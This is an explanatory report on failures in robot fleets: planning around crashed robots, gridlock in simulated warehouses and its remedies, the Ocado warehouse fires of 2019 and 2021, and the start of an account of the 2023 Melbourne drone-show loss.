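*Fault-Tolerant Offline Multi-Agent Path Planning* also reports tests on two much larger maps, with one crash and a limit of five minutes. The algorithm solved these shares of the cases:

| Map | Model | 20 robots | 40 robots | 60 robots | 80 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Synchronous | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
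| Warehouse | Sequential | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Paris streets | Synchronous | 100% | 84% | 52% | 4% |
| Paris streets | Sequential | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These floors were almost empty. On the warehouse map, 80 robots fill 0.2% of the 38,756 free cells, whereas Li and colleagues' simulated robots filled up to 38.9% of theirs. In the model that allows for ordinary delays, the algorithm failed every case with 40 or more robots.

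The algorithm can fail to find a plan even when a safe one exists. In one example the researchers constructed, completely separate routes would have solved the problem, but the algorithm began with routes that shared cells. It never revises the main routes, so it failed when it later reached a combination of crashes for which it could find no backup. Any plan it does produce is safe under the problem's assumptions.

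Much of the difficulty arises because robots have different information about which robots have crashed. A central server could report each crash to all the robots and replan their routes, as many warehouse systems can. The layout conditions would still apply, since replanning cannot help a robot whose only way out is a blocked doorway.

### Pushing the robot aside

Robots might still be able to move the obstacle without a server or a reliable detector. In *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments*, Aina, Bagheri and Goldman (2025) sent three robots into a three-metre tunnel to fetch magnetic pellets. A fourth robot lay switched off across the middle. Each working robot kept a tally of where in the tunnel it had bumped into other robots. Repeated collisions in one place suggested a broken robot, since collisions with moving robots are spread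 along the tunnel. On the way out, a robot pushed against any robot it judged to be broken. On the way in, it tried to get past or turned back, because pushing would have driven the obstacle deeper.

In 30 minutes, these robots delivered nearly twice as many pellets as robots without the tally. The evidence is weak because each method had only three trials, and the broken robot was clearly less of an obstruction by the end in only two of the three. The statistical test compared trials of the same method with one another, so it does not test whether one method outperformed the other. The researchers also report that pushing fails in dead ends and that the method works less well as the number of robots grows. The robots were 32 centimetres long and designed to tolerate collisions, and a warehouse robot on rails would be harder to push aside.

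### Fencing off and fetching a broken robot

AutoStore makes storage systems in which robots drive on a grid of rails above stacked bins. AutoStore's *Reliability* gives a mean time between failures of over 3,000 hours. In slides for a 2023 talk, Okumura and Tixeuil give the company's figure as 125 days (3,000 hours) for one robot. If the figure is per robot, a fleet of 100 has a failure about every 30 hours, and a fleet of 500 about every six hours.

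AutoStore says its software first tries to fix a problem by itself. If that fails, the software can close off the affected area while the other robots keep working. The company describes stopping the whole system as a last resort.

When a robot fails, the area closed to other robots can be much larger than the robot itself. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a warehouse simulator that marks out a safety corridor so that a person can reach a failed robot. The other robots have to avoid this corridor. If a robot fails 20 cells from the edge, a corridor three cells wide closes 60 cells and may cut off routes that the robot alone would have left open.

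The tests covered only temporary failures, in which a robot had a 1% chance of failing and recovered after 40 steps. With one common planner, throughput fell from 0.36 in the basic scenario without failures to 0.26 with them, and computing time rose about 46-fold. With a simpler planner that rerouted robots locally, throughput fell from 0.34 to 0.25, and computing time only about quadrupled. If the 1% chance applied at every step, each robot was out of action about 29% of the time, which could by itself explain the lost throughput. These results are therefore weak evidence that the failures spread.

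Fetching a robot is more disruptive than closing off the area around it. Möller's *Adding and Removing a Robot from the AutoStore* gives instructions from Kardex, a company that supports these systems. If the robot can still move, staff can bring it to an exit by remote control. If it is stuck on the grid, they stop the whole system, travel out on a service vehicle, switch the robot off and push it to the service area. The system can restart once everyone is off the grid and the doors are closed.

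After a collision, Möller's *Robot Crash Response* instructs staff to remove the robots involved, inspect the rails and close off any damaged track. Staff must also compare the real position of every remaining robot with its position in the software, because one wrong position could cause another collision as soon as the system restarts.

The working time lost to full stops rises steeply with the size of the fleet. If every robot stops for 20 minutes while someone fetches the broken one, a fleet of 100 loses 33 robot-hours and a fleet of 500 loses 167. The larger fleet also has five times as many failures, so it loses 25 times as much working time in total. *Robotic service device and handling method* (2024), a US patent, gives the same two reasons for sending a rescue robot instead of a person. The rescue robot would drive to the broken one, latch on and take it to a maintenance area. Nobody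 would have to walk onto the grid, so the other robots could in principle keep working.

At one failure every six hours, stopping for 20 minutes each time would idle the fleet of 500 for more than 5% of the day. AutoStore reports 99.7% uptime across hundreds of systems, which suggests that most failures need no such stop. But AutoStore counts only stoppages caused by errors, and only from the moment someone starts the repair. If a system stops for ten minutes and the repair begins after five, only five minutes count against uptime. A site where a technician takes an hour to arrive can therefore report the same uptime as one where a technician arrives within a minute. The company's other measure, system availability, includes the whole stoppage.

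## How crowding leads to gridlock in robot warehouses

A warehouse fleet can come to a standstill even when no robot has broken down. If too many robots share the aisles, they block one another, and in the worst case almost none finishes a task.

If every robot always has a task, a simple formula describes the fleet:

throughput = number of robots ÷ average trip time

A trip lasts from the moment a robot receives a destination until it arrives, including any waiting. More robots raise throughput only if trips do not lengthen in the same proportion. Suppose a warehouse measures the following:

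| Robots | Average trip | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 steps | 2 tasks per step |
| 200 | 80 steps | 2.5 tasks per step |
| 300 | 150 steps | 2 tasks per step |

The second hundred robots add half a task per step, and the third hundred cancel that gain.

Slow trips can also cause crowding that slows trips further. Rearranged, the formula gives the number of robots that a workload requires: tasks per step × average trip time. If orders arrive at two per step and trips take 50 steps, 100 robots can keep up. If a jam lengthens trips to 80 steps, the same orders need 160 robots. If the operator then sends 60 more into the aisles, trips get even longer. This feedback can also occur without adding robots. A waiting robot occupies a cell that others need, so they wait too and block more cells. Robotaxis can block one another on city streets in a similar way. When a delay spreads through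 a fixed plan, no robot ends up later than the one that started it, but delays from crowding don't have this limit.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Relief Annealing*, simulated gridlock on a common test layout, a 33-by-36 grid with 240 shelves. No robot broke down or ran late. With 175 robots, the fleet finished a median of 5.4 tasks per step, so each task took a robot about 32 steps. With 200 robots, which filled only about a fifth of the cells open to them, eight of ten runs ended with the fleet finishing less than one task per step. With 250 or more, every run ended below 0.4 tasks per step.

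Throughput was highest just before the collapse, so a manager who kept adding robots while it rose would have had no warning. The average trip length would have been little help either, since it was already about 30 steps with 150 robots.

The collapse also depended on the planner. Luo and colleagues repeated the test with PIBT, a simpler method in which robots choose one step at a time and a high-priority robot can make others move out of its way. Throughput peaked lower, at about 4.4 tasks per step, but stayed there up to 400 robots, the most they tested. On a floor nearly four times as large, however, PIBT also deadlocked with 1,200 or more robots.

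### Planning only a few steps ahead

The planner that collapsed uses the rolling-horizon method of Li and colleagues, which replans at regular intervals and resolves only the collisions expected in the next few steps. Beyond those steps, it routes each robot straight to its destination, ignoring the other robots. Many of the collisions it leaves unresolved will never happen, because robots will have received new destinations by then.

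Ignoring collisions beyond a short time window saves a lot of computing time. On a 37-by-77 map of a sorting centre with 700 robots, each update took 16 seconds without a window and 3 seconds with a window of five steps. The window reduced throughput by less than 3%. With 800 robots, the planner without a window could no longer finish an update within a minute.

A window that is too short can cause a deadlock. In Li and colleagues' example, two robots meet head-on in a single-file corridor that is part of a loop. Each is three steps from its destination, on the far side of the other. The planner has a window of two steps and replans every two steps. It compares two plans:

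- One robot drives straight on, which takes 3 steps, and the other backs out and goes round the loop, which takes 9. The total is 12 steps.
- Both robots wait for two steps and then drive through each other. The total is 5 + 5 = 10 steps.

The second plan is impossible because the robots would collide. The planner chooses it anyway, since it is shorter and the collision lies just outside the window that the planner checks. Two steps later the robots are still in the same cells, so the planner makes the same choice again, and the robots wait forever.

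Li and colleagues remedy this with a progress check. After each update, the program counts the robots that will be closer to their destinations at the end of the window. If too few will be, it lengthens the window and plans again. In the example, a window of three steps is enough, because waiting no longer gives a shorter total and one robot can reach its destination within the window.

In the main experiments, the check required progress from only one robot, even in a fleet of 1,000. In a test with 60 robots on a 33-by-46 map, a stricter check required all 60 to make progress. The window then averaged about ten steps, and throughput was 2.10 tasks per step, compared with 1.72 for a fixed window of five steps and 2.02 for a fixed window of ten. Each update took 0.35 seconds, compared with 0.07 and 0.17 seconds for the two fixed windows.

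Li and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot guarantee that every robot arrives. Suppose many robots are driving east and west through a crossing and one needs to go north. The fleet finishes the most tasks if that robot waits while the others keep moving, so the northbound robot may wait indefinitely, even with an unlimited window. The researchers still chose to maximise throughput.

### One-way lanes

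Two robots that meet head-on in a narrow aisle can pass only if one backs out. One-way lanes prevent such meetings. *The Study of Highway for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Li and Sun, 2023) added them to rolling-horizon planning in simulated warehouses with single-file aisles. Strict lanes forbid driving against the lane's direction, while soft lanes allow it but make the planner count each such move as longer than it is.

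Lanes lengthen journeys, which matters most on a small floor with few robots. On a map with nine blocks of shelves and about eight robots, strict lanes cut throughput from 0.39 to 0.23 tasks per step. Li and Sun's measurements for soft lanes with a heavy penalty show why, as robots waited 2.2 steps per trip instead of 2.5 but drove for 29.8 steps instead of 17.7.

On a map with 225 blocks and about 157 robots, detours were a smaller part of each journey. Strict lanes reduced throughput only from 1.75 to 1.68, and they cut planning time from 22 seconds per update to 1.3. The 1.75 figure probably overstates throughput without lanes, because it leaves out the 95 of 100 runs in which an update took more than a minute.

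Lanes were also more useful when the floor was crowded. As Li and Sun raised the number of robots on the smallest map from 5% to 20% of the free cells, throughput without lanes began to fall, while throughput with lanes kept rising and overtook it.

Li and colleagues' simulation of 1,000 robots on the sorting-centre map also used one-way lanes. Throughput rose from 12.4 tasks per step with 400 robots to 28.8 with 1,000, which means the average trip lengthened only from about 32 steps to 35. The floor was nearly twice as crowded as the one where Luo and colleagues' fleet collapsed. The lanes may explain only part of the difference, because the sorting centre also has small, evenly spaced obstacles that leave many alternative routes.

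### Routes that avoid crowds

Fixed lanes apply even where traffic is light. In *Congestion Mitigation Path Planning for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Navigation in Dense Environments*, Kato, Okumura and colleagues (2025) instead have the route planner penalize busy junctions. To calculate a junction's penalty, the program counts the routes entering from each side, adds one to each count, multiplies the results together and subtracts one. Twenty robots entering from the same side give a penalty of 20, while five entering from each of four sides give 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 − 1 = 1,295. The set of routes with the lowest total penalty therefore tends to have robots driving in the same direction or keeping to separate areas.

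The program gives each robot only a rough route from junction to junction, and PIBT handles the individual steps. With 1,500 robots in a benchmark warehouse of about 160 by 60 cells, throughput was 58.1% higher than with PIBT alone. On a 64-by-64 map with scattered obstacles and 1,900 robots, the gain was 15.7%. On a map with unavoidable single-lane bottlenecks, throughput fell slightly because the detours were longer and still led through the same bottlenecks.

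PIBT alone is a weak baseline. It plans only one step ahead, and it did much worse than the best planners in the experiments described next. So the 58.1% gain over it does not show that PIBT with crowd-avoiding routes would outperform those planners.

### Robots that back out of a jam

Planners that rank robots and plan their paths in that order depend heavily on the ranking. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to choose the ranking. The network learned by trial and error in simulation, with penalties for long distances, robots that stayed stuck and rankings that left a robot without a path.

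The researchers used two maps. One resembles an Amazon warehouse and is about half the size of Li and colleagues' 33-by-46 grid. The other is shaped like a warehouse run by the automation company Symbotic, with narrow aisles and obstacles in 57% of its cells. Each planner had one second per update. The table shows the total tasks finished in 800 steps, calculated from the published averages per robot. "Rolling-horizon search" is the kind of planner that collapsed in Luo and colleagues' tests.

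| Map | Robots | Rolling-horizon search | Random ranking | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-style | 80 | 1,770 | 2,468 | 2,544 |
| Amazon-style | 100 | 492 | 2,592 | 2,884 |
| Amazon-style | 120 | 404 | 2,609 | 3,067 |
| Symbotic-style | 80 | 1,666 | 1,321 | 1,470 |
| Symbotic-style | 100 | 1,404 | 1,139 | 1,538 |
| Symbotic-style | 120 | 211 | 985 | 1,357 |

The learned ranking helped most on crowded floors. With 80 robots on the Symbotic-style map, the search was still better. With 120 robots, the learned ranking also beat the planner that won a 2023 robot-coordination competition, by 8% on the Amazon-style map and 13% on the Symbotic-style map, though results on the Symbotic-style map varied between runs by more than that difference.

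To find out how the network dealt with jams, the researchers used random rankings to create one among 100 robots on the Symbotic-style map. At the 30th update they switched to learned rankings. The fleet began to recover about 15 updates later, and by the 100th update there was much less congestion than in a run that kept the random rankings.

During the recovery, robots drove away from their own destinations. The network gave higher priority to robots deep in the jam, even when others were closer to their goals. For example, if robot A was at the mouth of a narrow aisle, close to its goal, and robot B needed to get through but was stuck behind other robots, A had to back up and let B through before moving forward again. The researchers traced this behaviour in a single run, which shows how the method can clear a jam but not how reliably it does so.

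### Moving the shelves

A warehouse can also relieve crowding by changing where robots need to drive. Luo and colleagues estimate, for every cell, the share of trips that pass through it if all robots take shortest routes. Call the largest share *s*, and let *c* be the greatest number of robots that can enter one cell per step. The busiest cell then has to admit throughput × *s* robots per step, which cannot exceed *c*:

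throughput ≤ *c* ÷ *s*

On the original 33-by-36 layout, 13.9% of trips passed through the busiest cell. The researchers estimated *c* from their simulations as 0.73, which implies a limit of about 5.2 tasks per step however many robots there are. This bound is only approximate, since throughput in the simulations peaked slightly higher, at 5.4. The calculation also ignores the detours that robots sometimes take.

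The researchers' program moves one shelf at a time, searching for layouts that keep trips short and reduce traffic through the busiest cell. It needs no simulation of the fleet and took 19 minutes on one processor core. The new layouts reduced the busiest cell's share to about 6%, which raised the limit to about 12 tasks per step. With 300 robots, median throughput was 9.7, and only one run in 50 collapsed.

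This raised the number of robots at which the collapse occurred but did not prevent it. With 350 robots, 12 of 50 runs ended at between 1 and 6 tasks per step, while the others reached about 11. On a 66-by-69 floor, the original layout collapsed by 450 robots, while the new layouts did not collapse in any of the 36 runs with 900.

Minimising travel distance without accounting for crowding made matters worse. The program packed the most popular shelves into a dense band in the middle, and all 100 simulations of these layouts, with 250 or 300 robots, collapsed.

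### Using fewer robots

Capping the number of robots can reduce gridlock without new software or shelves. On Zheng and colleagues' Amazon-style map, the rolling-horizon search did best with 60 robots, which finished 2,343 tasks. With 120 robots, it finished only 404.

Part of this fall came from the planner. With more robots, it had more conflicts to resolve in the same second, and when it ran out of time, its unfinished plan had to be patched up. Robots share the planner's computing time as well as the aisles, and a crowded fleet can overload both.

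The right cap therefore depends on the software as well as the building. With learned rankings, the best number of robots on the same map was 120 instead of 60. The right cap also depends on demand. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, robots visited the workstations on the left twice as often as those on the right. The improved layouts then collapsed at 300 robots, even though the program had accounted for the uneven demand. A cap that is safe on an ordinary day might be too high during a sale.

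Both groups kept the number of robots fixed during each run, so they did not test whether removing robots would clear a jam that had already formed. Their results do suggest that capping the number of robots can prevent gridlock.

### How well simulations match real warehouses

The simulated robots in these studies move exactly as planned. Li and colleagues state this assumption and point to methods such as the dependency graph for carrying out plans with real robots.

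The simulations also paused the clock while the planner was working. With 1,000 robots and a window of ten steps, each update took 21 seconds, and a new one was needed every five steps. The planner could keep up with a real fleet only if each step lasted more than four seconds, but a robot moving at two metres per second crosses a one-metre cell in half a second. Faster computers would narrow this gap, but the 1,000-robot result does not show that the planner could have run such a fleet in real time.

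Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic simulator for *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices*. Its robots accelerate, brake and turn, their moves take uncertain amounts of time, and messages arrive late. The robots keep driving while the planner works. A quarter turn takes two seconds, as long as driving four cells at full speed, but most path-finding research assumes turns take no time. Planners that accounted for turning had higher throughput when they finished planning in time, but they could handle fewer robots.

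In simpler simulations, Li and colleagues had found that the length of the window hardly affected throughput. But in Yan and colleagues' tests, with up to 2,000 robots, small fleets did best with short windows and frequent updates, while large ones did better with longer windows and less frequent updates. Yan and colleagues changed the window, the replanning period and the planner's time limit together, so the gain for large fleets may have come partly from the extra computing time.

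More frequent replanning did not always help, because each new plan starts from where the planner expects the robots to be, and that estimate was never exactly right. When a plan failed, one method resolved collisions by making robots wait, which caused congestion on a map of large rooms joined by narrow openings. PIBT did better on that map because it tends to keep robots moving.

Yan and colleagues warn that idealised tests could systematically overestimate performance. This is plausible, and Xu and colleagues report that leading methods often falter in their simulator once it includes realistic motion and breakdowns. Yan and colleagues' experiments compare planning methods within one realistic simulator and show that the best method can change with the fleet and the map. But they do not measure how far results from an idealised test would differ from those in a working warehouse.

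Invented floor plans may be a smaller problem than idealised motion. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) gives results for one planner on the layouts of six real warehouses and one invented layout. Each robot completed 17.0 orders per hour with 16 robots on the invented layout, and 16.4 with 17 robots on a real one. However, the orders appear to be simulated, and the largest fleet had only 65 robots.

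Gridlock has appeared in simulations with several planners and maps, which is good evidence that a fleet can gridlock even when no robot is faulty. The number of robots at which it starts varies so much between planners and maps that an operator could not safely rely on the number from a published test.

### What large operators disclose

*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, reports that Amazon has hundreds of thousands of robots in its warehouses. Luo and colleagues cite a 2022 Amazon article that puts the number in a single building at up to 4,000. Amazon acknowledges that interactions among hundreds of robots produce congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves, which delay their work.

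Operators have also contributed to the published research, but mostly with stylised maps. Amazon employees co-wrote Li and colleagues' study, and Symbotic employees co-wrote Zheng and colleagues'. The Symbotic-style map does not have the exact dimensions of a real warehouse.

*DeepFleet* describes four models that predict how robots will move, trained on data from real warehouse floors about robots' positions, destinations and interactions. Amazon tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors that it had left out of the training. Each model predicted the robots' movements over the next 60 seconds, and the researchers compared these predictions with what the robots had done.

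The best overall model predicts each robot's next action from its own recent history and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. Its predicted paths were off by an average of 8.7 metres, even after adjusting for differences in timing. Its estimate of the share of travel time that robots lost by getting in one another's way was off by 3.4% of the true value, compared with 187% for a model that treated the whole floor as an image.

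Amazon hopes to use such models to forecast congestion, choose better routes and reschedule work before jams form. The published tests measure only how well the models predict traffic, so they do not show that a fleet using them would finish more tasks. And because a week of records consists mostly of ordinary traffic, a model could predict that traffic well and still miss a rare gridlock, or predict it only a minute ahead.

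## The two Ocado warehouse fires, 2019 and 2021

Jams and breakdowns delay a warehouse's work, but when robots work on top of densely stacked goods, a fault can also start a fire. This has happened at least twice at Ocado, a British online grocer that sells its warehouse technology to other retailers. In February 2019, a fire destroyed the company's warehouse in Andover, in southern England. In July 2021, a fire at its warehouse in Erith, in London, damaged less than 1% of the grid the robots drive on. Ocado attributes the smaller loss to its fire-protection measures, many of which it says it introduced after the first fire.

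### The grid at Andover

Andover had two grids, a chilled one and a room-temperature one that Ocado calls the ambient grid. Each was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, according to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019). Robots drove on the top surface and picked groceries from below, much as in the AutoStore systems described earlier.

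In a conventional warehouse, aisles for forklift trucks separate the racks. A fire has to cross an aisle to reach the next rack, and firefighters can walk down the aisles. Andover's grids had no aisles and were not designed for people to enter. This layout fit more goods into the building, but it removed slack that would have been useful in a fire.

The fire authority first said there were over 500 robots, then over 1,000 in its *Presentation* (2019), while IFSEC Global's *Ocado blaze* (2019) put the number at 1,100. If 1,000 robots were spread evenly over both grids, each had about 19 square metres and was a little over four metres from the next. FIRE Magazine's *Robot wars* gives their top speed as four metres per second, at which a robot covers that distance in about a second.

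### How the Andover fire grew

The fire authority reconstructed the first hour partly from Ocado's own camera footage, which showed the fire starting:

| Time on 5 February 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | Electrical arcing at a charging robot starts the fire |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire, and staff try to put it out themselves |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers start |
| Soon afterwards | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes |
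| About 02:45 | Staff, having turned the sprinklers back on, call the fire service |

The time of the call is approximate. The authority puts it about half an hour after the engineer saw the fire, whereas Insurance Journal (2019) gives 02:34. By either account, the fire had been burning for most of an hour by then.

ESM Magazine's *Electrical fault caused fire at Ocado distribution centre* reports that a fault in a charging unit at the edge of the ambient grid set fire to the plastic lid on top of a robot. Ocado, its insurer FM Global and the fire service reached this conclusion together. Ocado and FM Global, which had designed the sprinklers, had an interest in the outcome, but the footage makes the finding fairly secure.

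The building had a system that sampled the air for early signs of fire. According to the fire authority, it "did not detect the fire as designed", and the authority's reports do not explain why. Each robot produced about a gigabyte of data a day, according to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, but the authority mentions no warning from that data either. The cameras recorded the fire from the start, yet nobody responded until the engineer saw it 34 minutes later.

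FM Global had designed the sprinklers to hold a fire in check until the fire service arrived, which relied on someone calling promptly. According to BAFSA, a British trade body for the sprinkler industry, staff instead turned the water off, hoping to put the fire out themselves. The fire authority found that the fire grew significantly during the five minutes the water was off, and called the shutdown a significant factor in the sprinklers' failure.

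For much of the first day, the fire seemed to be under control. Ocado Group's *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019), issued the next morning, says the company had believed the fire was contained in a corner of the ambient grid. The fire spread overnight, collapsing part of the roof and substantially damaging most of the building.

The long interval makes it harder to judge how much the five minutes mattered. BAFSA argues that uninterrupted sprinklers could have kept the fire small for many hours while firefighters reached it. But the fire had burned for 45 minutes before the sprinklers started, and by then it may have been deep enough in the crates to keep burning despite the water. BAFSA's members sell sprinklers, and the fire authority published its findings partly to promote sprinklers. The authority's account still deserves more weight, because its investigators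 had seen the footage of the fire growing.

Firefighters tried water jets, foam and an ultra-high-pressure lance, and cut holes in the roof, but could not reach the centre of the fire. According to FIRE Magazine, a rooftop tank of ammonia for the refrigeration system was a further danger. The emergency services set up a 500-metre cordon and evacuated nearly 100 residents. The fire burned for four days and the building was a total loss. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019) reports that the fire cost Ocado £100 million and that the company planned to cut 400 jobs. The site had handled more than 30,000 orders a week, about a tenth of Ocado's capacity.

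In September 2019, the fire authority concluded that, given the late call and the sprinkler shutdown, no firefighting could have saved the building. The fire service was assessing its own work, so this conclusion calls for some caution. But according to FIRE Magazine, its officers had raised concerns before the fire about their ability to fight one there, during a routine visit after the warehouse was built.

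### How much of the loss came from the fleet

The Andover fire had very little to do with how the robots coordinated. It started with one faulty charger and a flammable lid. The smoke detection was part of the building, and people decided to delay calling the fire service and to turn off the water. The crates would have been just as hard to reach if no robot had been moving.

The fleet was physically coupled, so better traffic software would not have protected the robots from the fire. Robots, chargers and stock stood close together, with no gap wide enough to stop a fire. Once the fire had spread through the building, it became a common cause of failure for every robot, including those that had been working normally on the chilled grid.

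Moving robots might have made matters worse. IFSEC Global cites a report in The Times in which an unnamed firefighter said robots were still crossing the grid when crews went in, and that they got in the way. Ocado maintains that a safety system stopped every robot as soon as the fire alarm went off. Even if Ocado is right, the system would not have stopped the robots before the alarm, and the smoke detection had failed.

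According to the published findings, the fire started at a charging unit and was deep-seated in the stored goods. Before investigators announced the cause, FIRE Magazine speculated that a burning robot might have driven across the grid and set others alight, but the findings do not support this and do not mention a robot spreading the fire.

A few weeks after the fire, Ocado's chief executive, Tim Steiner, told reporters that the company saw no "fundamental issue with the design", Insurance Journal reported. That is a reasonable view of how the robots shared the grid, but it is harder to accept for the building, where a fire in a corner could grow too large for several hundred firefighters to control.

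### Three robots collide at Erith

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Erith and started a fire. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) says that the brigade received the call at 12:42 and that around 800 staff had left the building before the first crews arrived. About 100 firefighters attended. As at Andover, the fire was deep-seated, and crews brought it under control only at 02:17 the next morning.

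Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) reports that the sprinklers came on and that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. On a grid the size of one of Andover's, 1% would be 96 square metres, or about ten metres by ten. The fire protection at Erith kept the fire from spreading, but fighting it still took more than 13 hours.

The site reopened on 18 July, two days after the fire, but at first it only delivered orders packed at other warehouses. The grid was filling orders again within a week. Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) estimates that the disruption led to the loss of 300,000 orders, or about £35 million in revenue, by the end of August. The company expected to reach full capacity only by the end of November, more than four months after the fire, partly because it had chosen to add temporary safety measures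 at Erith. A fire can therefore reduce a warehouse's output by much more than the share of its grid that it damages.

Neither Ocado nor the fire brigade appears to have published why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire. Ocado's traffic control should have prevented the collision. According to Ingenia, each robot needs clearance before it moves and reports each square it leaves as free. This system resembles the dependency graph described earlier, and Ingenia says it prevents collisions even if a robot breaks down.

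One of the system's assumptions must therefore have failed. A robot might have slid past its stopping point because of a worn brake, or reported leaving a square while still partly inside it. The software might instead have cleared two robots for the same square. A worn brake can be limited to one robot, while a software error could be present at every site that runs the same program.

InternetRetailing's *Ocado reports sales growth as it expands its infrastructure* (2022) says Ocado had upgraded to a new series of robots that would prevent more fires from breaking out for the same reasons. If so, Ocado had identified a cause that it could address in the robot's design. But the article does not give the reasons, and outsiders cannot check whether the new robots remove them.

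### Whether Ocado's changes contained the second fire

Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault* lists several changes after the Andover fire. Ocado removed the plastic lids from its robots, which it said had served no practical purpose. It also installed more local smoke detectors and planned to add heat sensors to the ambient grid, where the fire had started. The chilled grid already had them. No other site used the faulty type of charger.

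In its statement about Erith, Ocado credits "fire attenuation measures", many of which followed a safety review in 2019, but does not list them. Ocado Group's *Final Results* (2022) repeats this claim to investors. The measures may have included unpublished changes, such as barriers or different sprinklers, as well as the published ones.

The two fires also differed in other ways:

| | Andover, 2019 | Erith, 2021 |
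|---|---|---|
| Start of the fire | Charging fault at the edge of the ambient grid, at night | Collision on the grid, exact place and time unpublished |
| Detection | Smoke detection failed, and an engineer saw the fire after 34 minutes | Unpublished |
| Call to the fire service | About an hour after the fire started | 12:42, delay unpublished |
| Sprinklers | Staff turned them off for five minutes | Came on, with no report that anyone turned them off |
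| Damage | Whole building | Less than 1% of the grid |

Removing the lids, one of the known changes, took some fuel off each robot and could have slowed the fire at the start, but the crates beneath still held plenty of fuel. Better detectors are a more plausible explanation, since late detection did so much harm at Andover. But the Erith fire happened around midday with about 800 people on site, so someone might have noticed it quickly without any new equipment.

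The sprinklers and the staff's response probably account for much of the difference. Ocado says that staff at Erith followed the correct procedures, and nothing suggests that anyone shut off the sprinklers. The 2019 review may also have led to better procedures, in which case Ocado deserves credit for more than new sensors. But the staff at Erith might have left the sprinklers running without any review.

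An earlier fire at Erith gives this view a little support. In August 2019, a fire there damaged a conveyor belt and an external motor, and one sprinkler head helped to suppress it, according to London Fire Brigade's *Fire at a warehouse* (2019). Staff evacuated, and the fire did not spread. But in Logistics Manager's *Small fire at Ocado's Erith fulfilment centre*, Ocado says the fire was in a container of waste packaging outside the building, where water reaches a fire much more easily than it would inside a block of crates.

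Ocado's claim has some support. The 2021 fire was deep-seated, like the one at Andover, yet it stayed within a small part of the grid for more than 13 hours. But with only two fires, and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much the new equipment contributed to containing it. Ocado also had a commercial reason to emphasise its technology, which it was selling to supermarkets around the world. A log of when each detector and sprinkler at Erith came on would be much better evidence than the company's summary, but Ocado does not appear to have released one.

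### Fire protection in other grid warehouses

No fire in a comparable robot grid seems to have been widely reported since 2021. This is mildly reassuring, but operators may not publicise small fires, and serious ones would be rare even with poor protection.

FM Global published guidance on automated storage in the same month as the Andover fire. According to IFSEC Global, it covers the design of containers and racking, the arrangement of sprinklers, and the independence of in-rack sprinklers from ceiling sprinklers. If the two are independent, a closed valve on one need not disable the other. The International Code Council, which develops building codes, stresses in a later article that the right protection depends on the layout and height of the storage and on the goods inside. The article also says that the 2021 fire "engulfed" Ocado's warehouse, which is wrong if Ocado's damage figure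 is even roughly right.

AutoStore argues that its own grid slows a fire because the solid-walled bins stand directly on top of one another, which limits the air inside. The company expects a fire to grow upwards and set off the ceiling sprinklers early. Fire Safety Search reports four large sprinkler tests on such a grid at Underwriters Laboratories in the United States. It describes them as very successful overall, but the damage exceeded the set limit in one test. Because the fires were set deliberately, the evidence does not rely on a company's account after an accident. However, the tests do not show how well sprinklers would work in Ocado's grids, or after a delay like the one at Andover.

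Some inventors propose dividing the grid instead. *Automated grid storage and retrieval system with passive fire prevention arrangement* (2025), a patent application, describes several smaller grids separated by fire walls. Robots cross between them on bridges, through openings that fire doors can close. AutoStore's *Automated grid storage and retrieval system with foam-based fire prevention system* also divides the grid into sections. Perrow recommended this kind of separation, and it would limit the damage even if detectors failed and staff made mistakes, provided the doors closed.

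Fire walls would make crowding worse, however. Suppose half of all trips cross a wall through a single opening one cell wide. The throughput formula from the previous section, with the same estimate of how many robots can enter a cell, gives a limit of about 1.5 tasks per step, compared with 5.2 on the undivided floor in that example. Four openings that shared the traffic equally would raise the limit to about 5.8, but each would need its own fire door. A robot that stopped in an opening when the alarm sounded could also keep the door from closing, so robots in the openings would have to drive clear before stopping.

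## The loss of 427 drones over Melbourne in 2023, and two later drone shows

In a drone light show, a fleet of small aircraft flies in formation and draws pictures in the night sky with coloured lights. Unlike a warehouse robot, a drone needs power just to stay in place. On 14 July 2023, the Australian Traffic Network launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne before a football match. Less than three minutes later, the pilots had lost contact with almost 400 of them. In all, 427 drones ended up in the water, and nobody was hurt.

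The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated the loss for two years and had unusually good evidence. The lead pilot had started recording the control computer's screen and microphone 50 minutes before the launch, and security cameras around the harbour filmed the flight. According to its report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the loss was caused by strong wind, which the pilots could have seen on their screen.

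### How the drones kept apart

Before the show, the pilots loaded each drone with its own list of timed waypoints. Each drone then followed its list independently, and some came within about 1.5 metres of each other. The drones had no sensors to detect one another, so they avoided collisions only if each was in the right place at the right time. Satellite positioning alone can be wrong by several metres, so a fixed receiver near the launch site supplied corrections that reduced the error to centimetres.

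The drones reported to the control computer by Wi-Fi. If a drone was more than 0.8 metres from its planned position, the screen showed a "T" error, for "too far". Close neighbours can collide before either triggers this warning. For example, two drones 1.5 metres apart will collide if each drifts 0.75 metres towards the other. A steady wind is less likely to cause this, because it pushes all the drones the same way, but gusts and differences in wind at different heights can push neighbours by different amounts.

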